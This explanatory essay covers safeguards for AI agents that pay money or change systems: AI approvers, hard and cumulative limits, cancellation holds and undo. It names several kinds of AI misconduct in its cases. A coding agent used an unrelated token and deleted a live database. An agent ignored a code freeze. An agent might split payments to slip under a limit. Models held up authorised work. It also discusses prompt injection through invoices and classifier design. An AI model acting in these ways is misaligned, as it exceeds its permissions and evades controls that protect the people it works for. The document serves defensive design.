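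The main difficulty in using an AI to approve payments is deciding what information to give it. Anthropic's classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of files and web pages the agent has read. This stops the agent from arguing for a bad action and keeps out malicious instructions hidden in documents. But a payment approver built this way would receive an instruction to pay suppliers and a proposed payment of $30,000 without the purchase order for $3,000, so it could not detect the discrepancy. Giving it the invoice as well would let a fraudster hide instructions to the approver there. A safer design would add only the amounts and account numbers from the company's own records.

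The firm Trajectory Labs tested 720 attacks with hidden instructions against three of Anthropic's models with the classifier on, and none succeeded. This is little evidence of the classifier's effect, because only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without it.

An AI approver must also keep track of who has authorised what. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) gives the example of an agent that may issue a refund while an employee has delegated authority to it, but may not issue the same refund after the employee withdraws that authority. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but treated a vague or earlier approval as consent. An outside test of an early version, reported in Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, found an 81% miss rate in deliberately ambiguous scenarios. The opposite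 mistake is also common. *DelegationBench* (2026) cites a test in which models wrongly held up authorised work far more often than they allowed unsafe work.

Models often make the same errors, so an AI approver may repeat those of the AI agent that prepared the payment. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026), which used Claude models to grade reviews by other Claude models, acknowledges that such evaluators can favour outputs like their own. A human approver may also check less carefully when they know an AI is checking the same payment, as people sometimes do when the other approver is human.

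*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends naming the person or role that owns each consequential decision and recording how often people approve without opening the evidence. Naming someone isn't enough, because an approver who never looks at the purchase order is responsible only on paper. An AI can't be responsible even on paper. If the clerk who requests payments can also edit the AI approver's instructions, one dishonest person controls both approvals.

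For large payments and changed bank details, the company should therefore let the AI stop a payment or send it to a person, but still require two people to authorise it. A second human check on the other 9,200 payments a month would cost more than it saved, but an AI with access to past payments and purchase orders could look among them for the four duplicates and the two payments for goods nobody ordered, which are worth $18,000 a month.

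## How do transaction limits bound a loss, and how are they set?

Approval fails when neither approver recognises the error, but a limit doesn't depend on anyone recognising it. If the example company sets a hard limit of $25,000 per payment, its software only has to compare the amount with the limit to stop a mistaken payment of $30,000, even if two people have approved it.

### Five kinds of limit

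The company could limit its AI agent in five ways:

| Kind of limit | Example | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Per transaction | No payment above $25,000 | Any number of smaller wrong payments |
| Per period (a cumulative limit) | No more than $2 million a day | Wrong payments within a normal day's total |
| Rate | No more than 100 payments an hour | A few large wrong payments |
| Permitted recipients | Only accounts on an approved list | Duplicate and oversized payments to real suppliers |
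| Relative to normal activity | No more than five times a supplier's usual payment | Wrong payments of a usual size |

A limit based on a supplier's usual payment can catch errors that a fixed limit misses. If the agent pays $3,000 on a $300 invoice, the payment is far below a fixed limit of $25,000 but ten times what that supplier usually gets. New suppliers have no usual payment, so they need a fixed limit as well. A list of permitted recipients should contain account numbers as well as names. Otherwise, a thief who has falsified a supplier's bank details can still receive the payment, because the supplier's name is on the list.

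The limit also has to be set somewhere the agent can't change it, such as in the payment software or at the bank. Telling the agent never to pay more than $25,000 is only an instruction, which it can ignore, as Replit's agent ignored the freeze.

### The largest possible loss

Suppose an agent goes completely wrong and every payment it makes is a loss. Let *m* be the limit per payment, *r* the most payments it can make in an hour, *T* the number of hours until somebody stops it, and *C* the cumulative limit for that time. Then

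loss ≤ the smaller of *m* × *r* × *T* and *C*.

With a limit of $500 per payment and 60 payments an hour, an agent that runs unnoticed for 8 hours can lose $240,000. A daily cap of $5,000 limits the loss to that amount. At full speed the agent reaches the cap in ten minutes, and any further delay in noticing that day does not increase the loss. This is the main advantage of a cumulative limit, because the time people take to notice, *T*, is usually the number a company knows least about.

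A $5,000 daily cap allows a loss of $15,000 if nobody stops the agent for three days. If the cap resets at midnight, an agent that goes wrong at 8 p.m. can spend $5,000 before midnight and another $5,000 after it. A rolling cap, which counts everything in the previous 24 hours, prevents this. Rate limits have the same weakness, since a limit of 60 payments per clock hour allows 120 in the few minutes around the hour.

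The formula gives the worst case, which can be far above the likely loss. The example company pays out about $1.5 million on a normal working day, so its daily cap has to be higher than that. With a cap of $2 million, an agent could lose in one day almost ten times what the company's errors cost in a month.

The company can bound its losses more tightly by capping riskier payments separately. It adds or changes about 300 accounts a month. If it pays each of them $3,000 in the following month, those payments average about $45,000 a day, so it could cap payments to new or recently changed accounts at $60,000 a day. A thief who falsified hundreds of accounts at once could then take at most $60,000 a day. The cap would not stop the eight false payments in a normal month, which are too small and spread out to reach it.

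### Small payments, several agents and different units

Splitting $30,000 into ten payments of $3,000 avoids a limit of $25,000 per payment. A fraudster might do this deliberately, and an AI agent might do it simply to finish its task after the software refuses the full amount. A cumulative limit for each supplier catches both. Deloitte's *Mind the gaps* reports that the EU's markets regulator, ESMA, expects trading firms to make cumulative checks for this reason.

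Separate budgets add up, so ten agents with a daily cap of $5,000 each can lose $50,000 a day between them. The documentation of Dakota, a payments platform, describes a similar problem with recipients. If each recipient has its own budget, adding a recipient increases the total the agent can spend, although nobody has approved a larger amount. Dakota therefore refuses to add a recipient unless the rule also has an overall ceiling on the amount or number of payments.

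Agents that share a budget may spend the same money twice. If $1,000 is left and two agents both read that figure before paying $800 each, they exceed the limit by $600. Dakota warns that reading the remaining budget doesn't reserve any of it, and checks the limit again when it receives the payment. To prevent this overspending, the software has to check the budget and deduct the payment in one step, like the database checks that Zheng and colleagues tested.

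Currency units are another source of error in transaction limits. Cryptocurrencies divide into different smallest units, so software must convert amounts in different currencies before adding them up. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase says that, in its spending controls, a per-payment cap that names one currency doesn't limit payments in any other.

Even a dollar limit can be misread if programs use different units. The *Payment Mandate* in the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), a standard for purchases by AI agents, defines the limit on a payment as a whole number of cents, but one of AP2's examples gives the maximum as 100.50, which looks like dollars. If one program wrote a $200 limit as 20,000 cents and another read the number as dollars, the agent could spend $20,000.

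For deletions, a limit should count the records affected. A single command can delete an entire table, so a limit of ten commands an hour protects very little.

### Citigroup's $444 billion order

On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London securities firm meant to sell $58 million of European shares but entered an order for $444 billion. No AI agent was involved, but the order passed through several layers of limits. Two British regulators later described what each layer did, in the Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) and the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024).

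The trader was hedging a client's trade by selling a basket of shares that followed an index. The order screen had one field for the basket's value in dollars and another for the number of index units. The trader typed 58 million into the units field. At roughly $7,700 a unit, this created a basket worth about $450 billion, with orders for 349 stocks in 13 countries.

The trader checked the value, but in a field that multiplied the number of units by the previous day's price. The price feed was unavailable, so the software used a price of −1 and displayed −58,000,000. That looked like the expected $58 million sale. Other fields on the screen showed the correct value.

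At 8:56 a.m. a window opened with 711 warnings, 65 from hard limits and the rest from soft ones. Only the first 18 lines were visible without scrolling. The trader could cancel everything or override the soft warnings, and overrode them without reading the whole list. A second window then showed the value of the remaining orders, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

The regulators quote several different totals because they counted the orders at different stages:

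| Stage | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| The trader entered the basket | 349 | $444 billion |
| Hard limits stopped some orders | 58 | $248 billion |
| The rest went to the trading system | 291 | $196 billion |
| The trading system rejected a few | 7 | $7 billion |
| The selling algorithm received the rest | 284 | $189 billion |
| Further controls suspended most of these during the sale | 242 | $163 billion |
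| No control suspended the others | 42 | $24.6 billion |

The FCA's shorter public summary says that controls blocked $255 billion, which is the $248 billion plus the $7 billion. In the last step, $189 billion minus $163 billion is $26 billion, but the final figure is $1.4 billion lower, a gap too large for rounding alone to explain. Citigroup sold the same amount, so the regulator may have subtracted those sales.

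The algorithm was supposed to spread the sales over the day, which accidentally served as a rate limit. In just under 14 minutes it sold less than 1% of the $189 billion it had received. Even so, an index of European shares fell to just over 4% below its previous close within five minutes. Citigroup lost $48 million, and two regulators fined it a total of £61.6 million.

Citigroup also had people whose job was to keep *T* short. Within six seconds, the trading system generated 284 alerts about orders above $25 million, but the team on duty, which was covering for absent colleagues, didn't pass them on. A second team's software filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders. The trader found the error at 9:07 while checking a colleague's work on another screen, and cancelled the order at 9:10, about 15 minutes after entering it. The second team sent an email 20 minutes after the cancellation.

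### Why $196 billion passed the hard limits

The hard limits on the order screen applied to each stock separately, capping it at $2 billion and 200 million shares. London had no hard limit on the basket's total. Citigroup's New York desk had had one since 2013, and by 2022 it was $4 billion. The FCA concluded that such a limit would have cancelled the entire basket.

Citigroup's limit of $2 billion per stock was far too high to replace a limit on the basket's total. The intended basket averaged about $166,000 per stock, so an order for one stock could be 12,000 times too large and still pass. Across 349 stocks, the limit allowed a total of $698 billion, more than the mistaken basket. Three days after the error, Citigroup reduced the limit to $250 million per stock, which would still have allowed $87 billion in total. The more important change came the following week, when Citigroup extended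 New York's $4 billion limit on the total to London.

Even a $4 billion limit is 69 times the intended $58 million sale, so an order 50 times too large would pass. But the desk also makes much larger trades, and the client's trade behind this hedge was worth about $1.1 billion. A fixed limit tight enough for a $58 million basket would block a $1 billion one.

A relative limit does better here. For orders that didn't go through its algorithms, Citigroup already had a hard limit of 95% of the number of shares normally traded in that stock in a day. The FCA found that applying the same limit to the mistaken basket would have blocked every order in it. A relative limit also allows larger orders for heavily traded stocks than for lightly traded ones.

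London had a soft limit of $100 million on the total, and the basket triggered it. But because of the missing price data, the warning showed only that the total could not be found, and it was at the bottom of the 711 lines. Software that can't calculate a total should treat the limit as exceeded. Dakota does this by refusing payments when it can't calculate how much of the budget remains.

Soft limits are useful for actions that are unusual but often correct, as long as people don't see the warnings so often that they stop reading them. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority, in November 2020 a trader on the same desk had closed a warning that accurately described a problem with the orders. Traders saw that warning frequently. That same year, internal auditors found that managers weren't monitoring how often traders overrode soft limits.

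The FCA criticised Citigroup for letting traders override the warnings without scrolling through them. But if the trader had been made to scroll through 40 screens, they might just have scrolled quickly. A single line showing the order's total beside the desk's usual total would have been easier to notice, although the trader also accepted a window that gave the total as $196 billion. Only a hard limit, which was missing, would have reliably stopped an order thousands of times larger than intended.

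### The agent that gave away its tokens

Nik Pash, the developer of an AI agent called Lobstar Wilde, gave it $50,000 in the cryptocurrency SOL and an account on the social network X. Strangers then created a cryptocurrency named after the agent, LOBSTAR, and gave it 5% of the supply. In February 2026 an X user asked the agent for 4 SOL, about $320, to treat an uncle's tetanus, and the agent sent all its LOBSTAR, about 52.4 million tokens.

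A popular explanation is that the agent meant to send about 52,000 tokens but misplaced the decimal point, the thousandfold error that Sikder reported. According to ForkLog, a cryptocurrency news site, this explanation began as a guess by another user of X.

Pash gives a different account in *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, posted under the name pashpashpash. Pash started a new session after the agent's previous one crashed. The agent read its old conversations and picked up its habit of buying tokens and giving them to people who asked for money, but not the fact that it already owned 52 million tokens. It bought about $300 worth, checked its balance only afterwards, mistook the entire balance for its new purchase, and sent it all.

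Pash's version is more convincing because he could examine the agent's records, and it explains why the agent sent exactly its whole balance. A misplaced decimal point would have produced that amount only by coincidence.

The size of the loss is also uncertain. The agent put it at a quarter of a million dollars, Pash at about $450,000, and Whale Alert's *AI trading bot Lobstar Wilde accidentally sent ~53M LOBSTAR* (2026) at $441,788. These figures are the number of tokens multiplied by a market price, but there were few buyers, and selling a large amount pushed the price down. The recipient made only about $40,000 from his sales. ForkLog reports that he sold all the tokens, while Whale Alert reports that he sold only some of them. Pash would have had the same difficulty selling, so he probably lost much less than $450,000 in cash.

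A hard limit of $500 per transfer would have stopped the gift under either explanation, provided the software converted every token into dollars. A limit on SOL alone would not have stopped it, because the agent sent a token that didn't exist when Pash set up the wallet. Blocking every currency without its own limit is therefore safer. Converting at the market price may overstate what the tokens would sell for, but that makes the limit stricter.

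### How payment standards express a spending limit

Pash gave his agent direct control of a wallet. Newer payment standards instead let a user sign a set of limits that other companies check before any money moves. Google announced one of these standards, AP2, in September 2025, and the FIDO Alliance, an industry group for login standards, is now developing it further.

Users approve the exact purchase if they are present, and otherwise sign what AP2 calls an open mandate, a digital record of what the agent may do. The *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives the example of a user who wants two concert tickets near the stage for no more than $1,000. The agent later fills in the exact purchase and signs it with its own key.

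An open mandate can limit the amount of each payment, the total budget, the recipients, the dates, and how often the agent may pay. The example company could authorise payments of up to $3,000 a month to its landlord for 12 months. To enforce a total budget, the software adds each new payment to what the agent has already spent under the mandate and refuses the payment if the sum exceeds the budget. This works only if whoever checks the payment has the complete running total.

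AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires the company that supplies the payment credentials, and the card network if there is one, to check these limits. They must use ordinary code, not a language model, because the standard treats the agent as a possible attacker. The screen where the user signs must not depend on a language model either. The standard also recommends that a mandate expire as soon as the task allows, which limits *T*. It doesn't yet cover agents that pass their authority to other agents, so it can't guarantee that several agents will share one budget.

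These limits are better at controlling how much an agent spends than what it buys. Mastercard has published a similar specification, Verifiable Intent. It enforces limits on amounts, recipients and merchants, but treats a product's name, brand, colour and size as information only, according to Ecosyste.ms' *agent-intent/verifiable-intent*. An agent could therefore buy shoes in the wrong size without breaking any enforced limit.

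### What the law requires of automated trading

In securities trading, the law requires hard limits. *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, by the law firm CMS, lists the controls that EU firms must apply before an order reaches an exchange: a permitted price range, a maximum value and volume for each order, a maximum number of messages, and a limit on how often an algorithm can repeat a trade without a person stepping in. ESMA also strongly recommends soft limits.

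CMS summarises ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), which followed a review prompted by the 2022 crash in Nordic share prices, at the time of Citigroup's error. The briefing explains a binding regulation but isn't itself binding. It says trading counts as algorithmic if an algorithm chose the price, timing or quantity, so a firm can't avoid the rules by having a trader authorise each order. According to Deloitte, firms must also be able to justify their limits with quantitative evidence, so a limit as loose as Citigroup's $2 billion would not be enough.

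The US Securities and Exchange Commission's market access rule, adopted in 2010, applies to brokers that have direct access to an exchange or provide it to customers. They must have controls designed to reject orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits, orders with an unreasonable price or size, and apparent duplicates. The broker, not the customer, must control these limits.

None of these rules apply to a company that pays its suppliers, but they offer a reasonable model. The example company could subject its agent's payments to a size limit, a rate limit and a duplicate check, all enforced by software that the agent's developers can't edit.

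### What a tight limit costs

The company can choose a limit by testing several against its past payments. Suppose this is what it finds for an average month, and a clerk needs ten minutes to investigate each payment that the limit stops:

| Hard limit per payment | Correct payments stopped | Clerks' time for these | Oversized payments stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | 1,500 | 250 hours | 6 |
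| $10,000 | 500 | 83 hours | 6 |
| $25,000 | 60 | 10 hours | 6 |
| $50,000 | 10 | 2 hours | 0 |

At $40 an hour, investigating the correct payments costs $10,000 a month with the lowest limit and $400 with a limit of $25,000. Both limits stop the same six errors, which together would cost $162,000. The $25,000 limit is therefore the better choice for these errors. The company hasn't yet made a mistaken payment of $20,000, but a limit below $20,000 would protect against one.

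The company saves the full $162,000 only if nobody releases a mistaken payment that the limit has stopped. Correct large payments still have to go out, so someone other than the agent must be able to release them, preferably with two-person approval. This brings back human judgement, but under better conditions, because with the $25,000 limit one in 11 stopped payments is wrong, compared with one in 500 of all payments.

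A limit can also cause a loss by stopping only part of an action. In May 2018, Citigroup had to buy and sell the same 3.5 million shares at the closing price to move a client's holding from another bank. The exchange rejected both orders because they exceeded its €20 million limit. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority, staff split the purchase into two and got an order for 2 million shares through before the closing auction ended. They noticed only afterwards that the sale had been rejected. Buying without selling pushed up the price, which fell back the next morning, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million. Its software now checks the exchange's limits before it sends an order. An agent that makes linked payments should likewise check that they all fit within the limits before making the first.

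People have a reason to raise a limit that slows their work, and they may never lower it again. Citigroup had a control that suspended sales of a stock after its price had moved by 5%. In March 2020, when the pandemic made share prices unusually volatile, Citigroup raised that threshold to 15%, and nobody reviewed it until after the error of May 2022. On the day of the error, the control suspended only eight orders, and the FCA found that it would have suspended more at 5%. An expiry date on the increase would have forced somebody to reconsider it.

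The people a limit restrains shouldn't be able to change it alone. Between January 2020 and February 2021, Citigroup's traders changed the maximum trade size in one system about 985 times without the approval that company policy required, which they didn't know they needed. This is evidence that a hard limit doesn't reliably restrain people who can edit it, but only weak evidence that the traders wanted to make larger trades, because the Prudential Regulation Authority mentions only 31 increases.

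Even an authorised change can disable more controls than intended. In 2021 Citigroup's technology staff switched off a check that duplicated one elsewhere, and a software bug switched off three other controls with it, including the one that stopped duplicate orders. An algorithm later generated more than a million orders for a single stock, at about 600 a second, before staff stopped it. The exchange noticed the problem first, because Citigroup's own monitoring relied on alerts from a control that was no longer running. After any change to its limits, the example company should submit an oversized test payment that can't reach the bank and confirm that the software still refuses it.

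## How long should a cancellation window be, and what can be undone within it?

A limit of $25,000 per payment stops the example company's six oversized payments, but false payments of $3,000 still go out. A cancellation window gives people time to notice them.

A cancellation window can be a *hold*, in which the action waits in a queue, or an *undo period*, in which the action takes effect at once but the system keeps the earlier state. With a soft delete, for example, records disappear from every screen but stay on disk for a set time, such as 48 hours.

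| | Hold | Undo period |
|---|---|---|
| When the action takes effect | After the window | Immediately |
| Typical use | Payments, messages | Deletions, changes to settings |
| How people notice an error | Somebody reads the queue | Something stops working or looks wrong |
| Main cost | Correct actions are late | Wrong actions do harm until someone undoes them |

A 48-hour cancellation window can be plenty of time to catch a mistaken deletion but far too short to catch a mistaken payment. When an agent deletes a customer database, staff usually find out within minutes because the programs that use it fail. A queued payment has no effects yet, so nobody finds the error unless they look.

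### What people need during the window

Someone who would recognise the error has to hear about the action before the cancellation window closes. If an agent changes a supplier's bank details, the software can write to the supplier at the address the company held before the change, since a thief may control any new one. Notices also have to be few enough that people read them. IT Brew describes a system for a cleaning company in which a second agent collects new records in a temporary store and alerts an employee, who can undo a change if the agent finds signs of duplicates or overwriting.

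The person who objects needs a working cancel command. If a clerk cancels at 4:59 and the hold ends at 5:00, the software has to show whether the payment went out. One person should be able to cancel even when a payment needs two approvals, because an unnecessary cancellation usually causes only a short delay.

The agent must not be able to shorten the window. Its credentials shouldn't let it release a held payment early, erase the saved copy, or reach the same result by a route that has no window. Exceptions for urgent payments are also a weak point, because a fraudster can write "urgent" on a forged invoice. A second approver, not the agent, should grant these exceptions.

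### Choosing the length

Suppose errors take 12 hours on average to surface, and the times follow an exponential distribution. This means that an error people will eventually notice is as likely to surface in the next hour after two days as it was at the start. If *m* is the average time and *q* is the share of errors that nobody ever notices, the share that a window of *w* hours catches is

(1 − *q*)(1 − *e*<sup>−*w*/*m*</sup>).

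The table applies this to the example company, with the window as its only safeguard. The last two columns assume that 30% of errors of each kind are never noticed, and that each day of holding makes 200 payments late every month, with a $40 fee for each.

| Window | Caught if people notice every error | Caught if they never notice 30% | Monthly saving | Monthly cost of delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
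| 12 hours | 63.2% | 44.2% | $90,000 | $4,000 |
| 24 hours | 86.5% | 60.5% | $123,000 | $8,000 |
| 48 hours | 98.2% | 68.7% | $140,000 | $16,000 |
| 72 hours | 99.8% | 69.8% | $142,000 | $24,000 |

The second day of holding saves about $17,000 more and costs $8,000, so it is worth having. The third day saves only about $2,000 more for the same cost. If *S* is what an unlimited window would save and *c* is the cost of delay per hour, the best length is

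*w* = *m* × ln(*S* / (*mc*)).

Here *S* is $142,800 and *c* is about $333, so the best window is 43 hours. If the late fees doubled, it would shrink only to about 35 hours. If errors took 24 hours on average to surface, it would grow to 69 hours. The company should therefore put more effort into measuring how quickly people notice errors than into estimating late fees precisely. It can record the time between each wrong action and the first objection, although the average will be too low because the record omits errors nobody has found.

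Most suppliers give their customers weeks to pay, so the agent can prepare each payment two days earlier to allow for the hold, and the money will still arrive on time. The hold is a problem only for payments that are already urgent.

The exponential assumption probably makes long windows look better than they are. Staff may notice some errors the same morning and others only when a supplier complains or an accountant checks the month's accounts. If they noticed 60% of errors after an average of 4 hours and the other 40% after an average of 20 days, a 24-hour window would catch 62% of errors and a 48-hour window only 64%.

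Fraud often takes a long time to surface. Victims of romance scams make around ten payments on average before they realise what has happened, according to the banking association UK Finance, quoted in LBC's *APP fraud losses have fallen by an estimated £73m per year*. Supplier fraud can also go unnoticed for weeks, because the real supplier may not complain until its invoice is overdue. Phoning the suppliers during the hold would therefore do much more to expose the company's eight falsified accounts than waiting another day, which would do little.

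The company should count the hold in working hours, because a 24-hour hold that starts on Friday evening ends before anyone is back in the office.

### How PocketOS lost its database

On Friday, 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business* (Aquino, 2026) describes the incident, drawing on an interview with PocketOS's founder, Jeremy Crane. The agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing. When it found that a credential didn't match, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a *volume*, a unit of storage at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway.

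The agent looked for an API token, a credential that lets a program give Railway commands, and found one in a file unrelated to the task. The token also worked for the live system, and a single command from the agent deleted the volume that held the live database. The incident took nine seconds, and Crane learned of it when his phone filled with messages that systems were going down.

According to ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took for an AI agent to wipe*, the agent, when asked for an explanation, wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment and had not checked whether the two environments shared the volume. An agent's account of its own reasons is weak evidence, but this one fits Aquino's report that the volume had the same name in both environments.

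Railway already had a 48-hour cancellation window for volumes deleted in the dashboard, its website for managing services. The company did not erase a volume until the window closed, and the person who deleted it could undo the deletion before then. But Railway's own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, explains that the API deleted volumes immediately and offered no way to undo the deletion. Railway had built the API for automated scripts, and developers who write such scripts expect a command to run as soon as they send it.

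If the API had had the same window, Crane could probably have reversed the deletion within minutes, because he noticed it almost at once. Instead he was still restoring service thirty hours later, and his customers were missing reservations and new sign-ups.

#### The backups

Accounts differ on what happened to the backups. Crane said that the deletion had also destroyed the backups on the volume, and Techlomedia (2026) reports that the most recent usable one was three months old. According to Abdelwahab, the command also deleted the backups' entries in Railway's system, which made them look unavailable in the dashboard. Railway keeps "disaster backups" at another site for events such as hardware failure, whether or not a customer has set up backups of its own.

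Railway recovered the database. Abdelwahab writes that PocketOS has all its data again, while PC Gamer says more cautiously that Railway recovered "a more recent backup". Either way, for more than a day Crane had no recent copy he could restore himself. An undo period is of little use if the command that deletes the data also deletes the backup, or hides it from the people who need it.

#### What Railway changed

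Deletions through the API now wait 48 hours too, as Railway's *Changelog #0288* announces. Railway also delays the deletion of the backups.

A narrower token would have prevented the deletion even without a cancellation window. Railway offers tokens that work for only one project or environment, but this one gave access to everything in the account. Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's setup process made the broadest token the easiest to create. Crane told a critic that PocketOS's mistake was keeping a key to the live system on its computer.

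The new window still covers only some ways of losing data. After the incident, the Railway customer docrocket-mad asked for help in *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup* because a command inside the database had destroyed its contents. The customer was told that the protection for deleted volumes did not apply because the volume was intact, and that Railway couldn't reverse individual database commands without a backup. An agent that can write to the database could cause the same loss today.

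In another thread, *Database Recovery*, persone950 reported deleting a live database by mistake, and Railway's support bot replied that Railway doesn't recover data lost to users' own actions. A company that read only about PocketOS might wrongly expect Railway to recover its data.

Customers can protect themselves from such commands by switching on scheduled backups. Railway keeps daily backups for six days, weekly ones for a month and monthly ones for three months. If a customer notices an error after ten days, the daily backups from before it are gone, and the newest usable weekly one may be up to a week older than the error. The customer can then recover most of its data, but not changes made between that backup and the error.

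### Holding a payment at the bank

Money is harder to get back than data because a company can't restore an earlier version of someone else's bank account. The company can hold a payment before sending it, and in some cases the law lets its bank hold the payment too.

A British bank must normally get a payment to the recipient's account by the end of the business day after it receives the order, according to the Regulatory Policy Committee's opinion *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024*. HM Treasury's regulations of the same name took effect on 30 October 2024. They let the payer's bank hold a payment until the end of the fourth business day after receiving the order if it has reasonable grounds to suspect fraud or dishonesty by someone other than the payer.

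If the bank receives an order on Monday, it has until the end of Tuesday to establish those grounds and to tell the payer about the delay, the reasons for it, and anything it needs from them. It can hold the payment until the end of Friday, but only to contact the payer or others who can help it decide. The bank must cover any charges or interest the payer owes because of the delay, even if the payment turns out to be genuine.

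Under the FCA's *Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments* (2024), a bank can't treat the four days as a standard waiting period and must send the payment as soon as it has established that it should. Suspicion must have a basis in fact, and an unusual payment isn't necessarily suspicious. During the delay, the money stays in the payer's account and earns interest, but the payer can't spend it.

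These rules would help the example company with only some of its errors. A forged change of bank details could justify a hold, but an extra zero in the amount could not, because nobody has deceived the payer. The rules cover only sterling payments within the UK, and all but the smallest companies can agree with their bank to opt out. A company that relies on its bank to hold suspicious payments should check whether its contract excludes the rules.

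A hold can cause an error. Some firms told the FCA that a seller might mistake a delayed payment for a cancelled one, even though the money could arrive days later. An AI agent could make the same mistake and send a replacement payment, so the payment software should mark the original as "held" and block a second payment for the same invoice.

It isn't clear how much fraud these holds prevent. Losses from authorised push payment fraud, in which criminals trick people into sending money, rose by 22% to £316 million in the first half of 2026, according to Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026). Losses might have risen further without the holds. UK Finance also dates fraud by when the bank closes the claim, so its annual totals can include scams from well before the holds began. Since October 2024, British banks have had to reimburse most victims, up to £85,000, according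 to LBC, although this doesn't recover the money from the thief.

### Rights to cancel, and payments that are final

US law generally gives consumers who send money abroad 30 minutes to cancel for a full refund, even if they don't suspect fraud, as long as the recipient hasn't collected the money or received it in an account. If errors took 12 hours on average to surface, only about 4% would surface within the 30 minutes. The right is more useful for mistakes that people notice as soon as they read the receipt. It doesn't cover a company's payments to its suppliers.

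Instant payments leave almost no time to cancel. In the euro area, the money has to arrive within ten seconds. In the United States, payments through FedNow, the Federal Reserve's instant-payment service, are final once they settle. The sender can ask for the money back, but the recipient may refuse.

A company that uses instant payments therefore needs its own hold before the order reaches the bank. It should also stop the agent from choosing the payment method, because switching from an ordinary transfer to an instant one can remove any time the bank allows for cancellation, even when the amount, recipient and account stay the same.

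### Undoing changes in software

A company can undo changes within its own systems by restoring a *snapshot*, a saved copy of everything at one moment. The software firm Rubrik sells a "rewind" feature that uses snapshots to reverse an agent's changes to files, databases and settings, according to IT Brew. But restoring a whole database also removes correct changes made since the snapshot. If the example company restores the midnight copy at 5 p.m. to remove one bad entry, it also loses every other entry made since midnight.

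To avoid this, the company can reverse individual actions. A PwC technology specialist interviewed by IT Brew recommends leaving critical changes to an ordinary script, which can save the original values or the exact opposite operation in an "undo file". Where no exact opposite exists, the software must take a compensating action.

Software runs compensating actions in reverse order because later steps often depend on earlier ones. Suppose an agent creates a supplier record, adds a bank account to it and pays an invoice. To undo this, the software first requests a refund, then removes the account, and then deletes the supplier record. If it deleted the record first, the refund would have no record to be matched to when it arrived.

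A planned reversal may fail when somebody needs it. Kang and colleagues' rules for scoring reversibility include reversals that work only while some condition holds, such as cancelling a booking that is free to cancel until noon. They describe the sequence of reversals their software finds as a hypothesis, not proof that recovery will succeed. A company can learn more by rehearsing the reversal on test records.

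### A restored agent may pay twice

Restoring the example company's database doesn't reverse payments the bank has already made. If the company restores a copy from before the day's payments, its agent will find about 500 invoices listed as unpaid and may pay them all again. At $3,000 each, the duplicate payments would total about $1.5 million, more than seven times what the company's errors cost in a month.

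Agents face a similar problem when a payment goes through but the confirmation gets lost. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah et al., 2026) tested this on 12 simulated tasks, such as renewing a subscription or making a wire transfer, using paired trials in which one ran normally and the other lost the confirmation. With two small AI models and software that simply repeated a request after an error, 53% of the lost-confirmation trials produced a duplicate action. Two larger models did no better overall, with rates of 66% for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 51% for GLM-5.2. The software resent failed requests up to three times, so a more capable model may have had little chance to prevent the duplicates.

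Unique keys, which let a service recognise a repeated request, eliminated duplicates in the subscription and wire-transfer tasks. But across all 12 tasks, they reduced the small models' duplicate rate only from 53% to 45%, because just three of the services recognised the keys. When Sah and colleagues made every service recognise them, the larger models produced no duplicates and recovered in 97% of the cases where they could do the task normally, up from 33%.

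Sah and colleagues tested four tasks in which a fault struck after the agent had made only some of several changes. No run that used ordinary keys recovered. Checking what had already happened before trying again allowed 26% of the runs to recover, all of them in the one task where the agent could see the unfinished work and had a way to complete it.

These experiments didn't include an agent restored from an old copy, but unique keys should work there too if the restored agent sends the same key. Software that derives the key from the invoice number will produce the same key again, and the payment service can reject the second request. If the software generates a random key and stores it in the database, the restore erases the key. The service may also delete old keys after a time. Before the agent restarts, the company should therefore download the bank's list of payments made since the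 snapshot and mark those invoices as paid.

After a restore, the agent may also repeat the same faulty plan. This is largely why a restore would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined.

### An agent that reverses failed repairs

Some systems use a separate agent to undo actions. *STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that repairs faulty cloud services without waiting for a person. Three of its agents detect the fault, diagnose it and attempt a repair. A fourth, the undo agent, reverses the attempt if it makes things worse.

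STRATUS judges this by a severity score:

severity = *w*<sub>1</sub> × alerts + *w*<sub>2</sub> × broken service commitments + *w*<sub>3</sub> × lost capacity,

where the weights *w* reflect how much each problem matters. It saves the state of the service, lets the repair agent run up to 20 commands, and calculates the score again. If the score is higher than before, or the service has crashed, the undo agent restores the saved state. STRATUS waits until the end of the attempt because a good repair can make things worse for a while. In one of the paper's examples, moving programs off a machine raises the score from 12 to 18 before it falls to 9.

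Each command goes on a stack together with the state it changed, and the undo agent reverses the commands starting with the most recent. STRATUS also has to refuse any command it can't reverse, or replace it with one it can. For example, it moves a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it.

Chen and colleagues tested STRATUS on 13 faults using GPT-4o, and it repaired nine. With only one attempt, it repaired two. When it could try again but not undo, it repaired three, because each new attempt had to start from whatever the last one had left behind. The full version took about 13.5 minutes per fault, compared with just over one minute for a single attempt. Thirteen faults is a small test, and GPT-4o is now an old model. A newer one might repair more faults at the first attempt, making the undo agent less necessary.

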